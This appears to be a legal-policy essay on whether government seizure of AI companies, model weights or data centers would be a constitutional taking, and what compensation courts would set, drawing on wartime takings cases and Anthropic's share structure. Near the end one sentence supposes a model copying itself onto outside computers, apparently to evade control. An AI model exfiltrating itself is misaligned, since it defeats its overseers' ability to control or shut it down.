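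The company would have a good answer in *Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court called the right to exclude others central to a trade secret and said the owner loses its property interest once "others are allowed to use" the data. The company would also lose whatever the government would have paid for access, and an extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Under *Penn Central*, the company's expectations and the character of the government's action would weigh in its favor, but the economic impact would be harder to prove.

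I think the company would have the better argument if the government used its copy of the weights for work it would otherwise have paid for. The company's case would be even stronger if the government shared the weights with a competitor, and much weaker if officials only tested the model for dangerous abilities. Congress could avoid the dispute by openly authorizing the government to take a copy and pay for it.

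### Control short of seizure

The government can also take a business without acquiring title to it. In 1943 it took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, made the mines' managers act as its agents and had them post signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court found no taking where the government had ordered gold mines to close during World War II to free miners and equipment for more essential work, but had not occupied or used the mines.

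Officials would probably be taking property if they took over an AI company's data centers and decided which models to run there, but they would have a much better defense if they only stopped the company from releasing a model.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. A takings claim over those 19 days would probably fail. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building was not automatically a taking, and courts have long given the government wide latitude over trade restrictions for national security. A permanent ban that made a model worthless would give the company a stronger claim.

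Congress could also order the owners to sell. In 2024 it required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app or face a US ban, and TikTok argued that this was a taking. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim that December. It found that the law had not deprived TikTok of all economic value, because ByteDance could sell all or part of the business, and that TikTok had not argued for a taking under *Penn Central*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a free speech challenge to the law without ruling on the takings claim. The owners of an AI company could therefore still challenge a forced sale under *Penn Central*, especially if the government allowed so few buyers that the price collapsed.

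Disclosure rules are further from a seizure. xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law, shows how specific a company has to be about the trade secrets it would lose. xAI argued that the law was a taking both automatically and under *Penn Central*. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the required summary would reveal any trade secrets. Hattingh notes that a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing a valuable new filtering method, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

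xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California filed its response on July 15, defending the law as a regulation of commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal was still pending on July 22, when the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on the need for transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). Even if xAI loses, a company ordered to hand over its weights would have a far easier time showing that a trade secret was at stake.

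### What a taking cannot deliver

The government can condemn stock, chips and files, but not employees. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so researchers at a seized company could quit. Many of the best could afford to, jhallard argues, and California's lack of non-compete agreements makes it easy for them to join a rival.

Much of what a lab's researchers know is also unwritten. According to jhallard, no reliable recipe exists for a frontier model, and success depends on judgment, luck and teams that work well together. The government could take a lab's training code and data, but another team might struggle to use techniques designed for a different model architecture. Money might not solve the problem quickly either. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

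A seized lab could therefore stall without a mass walkout. In jhallard's scenario, even before anyone resigns, retraining a model on government orders takes twice as long as usual because employees stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. After just three or four senior people leave, managers have to reorganize several teams, which slows projects that have nothing to do with the government.

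But a government with the weights, enough computing power and some competent engineers could run an existing model immediately, without further research by the lab. jhallard estimates that existing computing capacity could move to a new user within weeks, and accepts that some military uses need reliability more than the newest model. However, jhallard expects a model to fall behind the frontier within about three months, and Schneier and Sanders also say that frontier models lose their value within months.

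The government may depend less on a company's staff as AI companies automate their research. jhallard contrasts a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated work. The second lab would be much easier to run after a takeover, because the government could replace the executives and would already have the systems that did the research.

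## What the government would have to pay

The price of a seizure would depend on what the government took and when. The usual measure is fair market value, the cash price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. *United States v. Miller* (1943) was a U.S. Supreme Court case about land taken for a relocated railroad. The government estimated that one tract was worth $2,550 and deposited that sum with the trial court, and the tract's three co-owners withdrew it. At trial, witnesses gave their opinions of what the land had been worth on December 14, 1938, the day the government filed suit.

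The final price can differ from the deposit, and Congress cannot set it. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that courts determine just compensation. Either side in a federal land condemnation can usually ask for a jury. If the government denies that it has taken property, an owner seeking more than $10,000 must sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury.

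The price the government would have to pay for a listed company can change greatly in two weeks. Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) on November 18, when it and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). This valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). The stock closed its first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and had reached $112.71 by the morning of December 2 (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). At that price the company was worth about $2 trillion, roughly $500 billion more than at the IPO.

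Both sides could also dispute whether the share price was the right measure. The IPO covered only about 5 percent of the company's stock, and government lawyers could argue that investors competing for so few shares had pushed the price too high. The owners would answer that buyers of whole companies normally pay a premium over the market price.

### How courts have priced a business

A company's share price reflects its value as a going concern, which includes its customers, reputation and organization as well as its equipment. If the government takes only the equipment, it may owe nothing for the rest. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and returned it in March 1946. The family had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded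 rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776 for damage to the plant and machinery, but the trial judge did not let the jury consider the lost customers.

The Supreme Court approved the rent and, by five votes to four, told the lower court to reconsider compensation for the customers. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained that the government pays only for value that an owner could transfer to someone else. It does not pay for an owner's special attachment to the property. Nor does it pay for any special benefit it gains, because compensation is based on the owner's loss. If the government permanently takes a building, the owner can usually move the business and keep its customers, so the government does not pay for them. If it takes a water company and continues supplying the town, it has to pay for the business too. The laundry's owners won because they could not sensibly build a second plant while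 waiting for the first to be returned. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the customer lists.

If the government took over an AI company's data center for a year, the company would have a stronger claim to compensation for lost customers if nobody had spare chips to rent. It would need solid evidence, such as past earnings or the money it had spent on winning customers. The Court noted that even a business losing money could have going-concern value.

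Past earnings would justify only a small part of Anthropic's market price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which works out to about $7.4 billion of operating profit a year. At the IPO price, investors paid about 200 times that, mostly for profits they expect from future models.

The government does not have to pay for value that its own demand created. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a tug in October 1942 and offered $9,000 for it. The owner had bought it seven months earlier for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The Court of Claims put its market value at $15,500 and attributed $5,000 of that to wartime harbor traffic and the government's need for ships. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because the findings did not separate these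 two causes. It called a price inflated by the government's urgent need a "hold-up value". Courts must deduct any increase due to the government's need for that kind of vessel, earlier takings of similar vessels or a probable future taking, but not a general rise in prices.

By the same reasoning, the government could deduct any part of an AI company's share price that came from its own emergency demand for frontier models, but not the part that came from business customers or a general boom in AI stocks. A 1970 federal law directs agencies that buy land to ignore any fall in value caused by their own project. If official threats of a seizure drove the stock down, the owners would ask a court to apply the same principle to shares.

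If the government ran a company only temporarily, it and the owner would also argue about who should bear the company's losses. The Pewee coal mine lost $36,128.96 during about five months of government control in 1943, but the Court of Claims awarded only $2,241.26, mainly for a wage increase that a government board had recommended. The Supreme Court upheld the award, but the majority disagreed about why. In the opinion on FindLaw, Justice Black and three others thought that the government should keep the profits and bear the losses like any other proprietor. Justice Stanley Reed, who cast the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses that its own actions caused.

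Lower courts would probably follow Reed, whose view is narrower. An AI company that was already losing money on a training run when officials took control might then recover little of that loss. It would have a stronger claim if officials had ordered the run.

### Taking control without buying the company

Porcaro argues that the government might get control of Anthropic for far less than its market value. He imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51 percent would cost $102 million and give the government a majority of the votes. The remaining shareholders might sue, and Porcaro thinks they would have a better case if the government shut the business down than if it kept the business running much as before.

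Buying 51 percent of the stock would not work at Anthropic. The shares it sold to the public, called Class A, can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. The government could spend about $765 billion on 51 percent of the company and the founders could still outvote it. Two special shares control the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with securities regulators before the IPO:

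- **Class T:** The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds this share and uses it to elect a majority of the board.
- **Class F:** A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has this share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Neither share gives its holder any claim to Anthropic's profits or assets. Porcaro wrote shortly before the IPO, when the target valuation was $1.4 trillion. He thinks the government would owe something for the two shares, because control of Anthropic has value, but perhaps much less than $1.4 trillion.

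The wartime cases partly support him. Under *Kimball Laundry*, the government pays for what the owner lost, and the trustees would lose no income. Under *Cors*, the government would not have to pay extra for control just because it needed it urgently. The founders would lose more. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

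However, *Kimball Laundry* also quotes a warning from *United States v. General Motors* (1945). In that case, the Court objected to the government taking only the parts of an owner's interest that it wanted and leaving a remainder that might be useless. When the government takes part of a plot of land, it normally has to pay for any damage to the part that the owner keeps. The founders could argue that it should likewise pay for any fall in the value of their Class A shares. The government would reply that the holding company owns the Class F share, while the founders own their Class A shares separately.

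Public shareholders would have a harder case, because they never had control. The company disclosed in its S-1 that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. They could still argue under *Penn Central* that a controlling shareholder with no interest in profit had destroyed value they reasonably expected. They could also try to sue on the company's behalf if the government made it supply services or weights for less than their value.

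Porcaro thinks such claims are weaker because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit. But the S-1 says the company must balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. Delaware law lets holders of as little as $2 million of a listed company's stock sue to enforce that duty.

Taking the two shares might also fail to give the government lasting control. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the government took over the holding company and removed the founders, it could lose that share's votes after three months. The Class T share alone would let it choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Congress could override these terms by statute, but the more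 it rewrote the company's charter, the harder it would be for the government to argue that it had taken only two shares with no economic value.

Porcaro is probably right that a court would price the two shares far below the whole company, but later lawsuits could offset much of the saving. If the takeover cut the value of the other shares by a third from the IPO price, their holders would lose about $500 billion. The government would face the least legal risk if it changed little about how the company operated, but then it would have less reason to seize control.

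### What the weights alone would cost

Courts have no market price for the weights of a frontier model and would have to estimate one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's best model would cost $3 billion to train again, earns $10 billion a year in profit and will stay competitive for another nine months. Suppose also that the company would charge $0.5 billion to license a copy for the government's use only.

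| Measure | Amount (invented) | The taking it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $3 billion | The government seizes every copy of an unreleased model that the company can quickly rebuild |
| Lost profit | $7.5 billion (nine months at $10 billion a year) | The government seizes every copy of a model already on sale |
| License fee | $0.5 billion | The government keeps a secret copy while the company goes on selling access |

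Replacement cost alone would be too little for a model already on sale, because the company would earn nothing from it during retraining. If retraining took three months, the company would lose $2.5 billion in profit on top of the $3 billion replacement cost, or $5.5 billion in total. If it took more than about five and a half months, retraining would cost more than it saved, and the loss would be the full $7.5 billion.

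If the government published the weights, the company could still sell access, so a court would subtract from the award whatever the company could earn competing with others running the same model. The license fee works like the rent in *Kimball Laundry*. It would be too low if the government shared its copy with a competitor, but would not rise just because the model was unusually valuable to the Pentagon. Congress could also send such disputes to arbitration first, as it did with Monsanto's pesticide data.

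Even $7.5 billion is only 0.5 percent of Anthropic's value at the IPO, because investors are paying mainly for models the company has not built yet. The owners would probably claim more, arguing that customers who left while the model was unavailable might never come back.

### Ways to pay less or nothing

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, under which the government would take shares in the biggest AI companies without paying for them. According to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), the companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, and the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Half of Anthropic was worth $750 billion at the IPO price. Sanders argues that everyone should share in the wealth because AI companies built their models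 from humanity's collective knowledge, including books, songs and computer code that they mostly used without permission or payment.

Somin replies that calling a seizure a tax does not make it one. Otherwise, the government could take someone's house and call it a tax payable in land. He adds that almost every product depends on other people's accumulated knowledge, so the same argument could justify confiscating nearly anything. He thinks creators should sue for damages if companies used their work unlawfully, and the senator's plan would not compensate them.

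Somin is probably right about this plan, because it would take specific property and use it to control the companies. Congress would have much more freedom to impose a cash tax. Courts rarely treat even a heavy tax as a taking, although the Constitution requires Congress to divide some taxes on property among the states by population. But a cash tax would not give the government the control the senator also wants.

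A company that gives up stock voluntarily has no takings claim. In July 2026 news organizations reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such deals are voluntary, because the same government awards contracts to the companies and enforces antitrust law against them. In cases about building permits, the Supreme Court has ruled that officials cannot demand property in exchange for one unless the demand relates to the harm the project would cause. An AI company could cite those cases if officials demanded stock before letting it release a model. Its argument would be weaker if it had proposed the deal itself.

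Shareholders may object even when managers agree. The Financial Times' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* describes a lawsuit by Intel shareholders against the company's board and the government. The shareholders claim that the government had no right to demand stock in exchange for grants the Biden administration had already made.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government step in if the market rejected OpenAI and Anthropic. It would turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories, run their computing like a public utility and pay staff on civil service terms. Waiting until then is the simplest legal way to pay little, because the government would owe fair market value, which falls with the market. If a company went bankrupt, the government could buy its assets without using eminent domain.

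That collapse has not happened. Schneier and Sanders were writing in August, and in November investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had expected. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash before the IPO, so a sharp fall in revenue could still leave the company in financial trouble.

*Starr International v. United States* shows how shareholders can end up with no compensation after a government rescue. In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in return for almost 80 percent of its stock. Starr, a large AIG shareholder, sued for billions of dollars. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the stock, but it awarded no damages. The judge found that without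 the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim over the stock because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had decided not to sue.

The 2015 reasoning would help the government only if an AI company was about to fail, but the 2017 ruling could matter for a healthy company too. A tax payable in stock would probably make the company issue new shares to the government. The right to sue might then belong to the company, whose board the government would help choose.

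In a real emergency, the government can sometimes destroy property without paying for it. Courts have excused cities from paying for houses they demolished to stop a fire, as well as the army in *Caltex*. But in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), the Supreme Court required an immediate danger that left no time for delay, and said that even then the government must pay for goods it takes for its own use. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), an appeals court let a landowner sue after the Forest Service deliberately burned the landowner's timber while fighting wildfires. The government still had to prove that the danger was imminent and the burning necessary. Officials who deleted a model while it was copying itself onto outside computers might meet that test.

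### Who supplies the money

Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only money that Congress has appropriated. When the government starts a condemnation case, the agency involved normally pays from its own appropriations. A statute to take all of Anthropic's stock would have needed to provide about $2 trillion at the December 2 price. The government would get some of that back, because the company it acquired would hold its pre-IPO cash and about $79 billion from the offering, before fees.

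Owners who sue the government and win can be paid from the Judgment Fund. This permanent appropriation has no dollar limit and covers final judgments and settlements that no other appropriation covers. It pays when a court finds a taking that the government had denied, but generally not when the government started the condemnation case. In theory, a president could seize a company without paying, wait for the owners to sue, and let the fund pay them without asking Congress for money.

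In practice, that would be difficult without a statute. Owners can normally win compensation for a taking only if the officials had authority to act, and an unauthorized seizure should lead to an injunction, as in *Youngstown*. Congress has more reason to worry about vague statutes. For example, a court might decide that the Defense Production Act authorized an order for a company's weights and that the order was a taking. The fund would then pay.

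Congress could prevent this by barring the fund from paying for AI seizures. The fund usually pays out a few billion dollars a year, and a judgment for the full value of Anthropic would be hundreds of times larger. The owners might wait years for their money, but the government would owe interest for the delay. At 4 percent, a year's interest on $1.5 trillion would be $60 billion.
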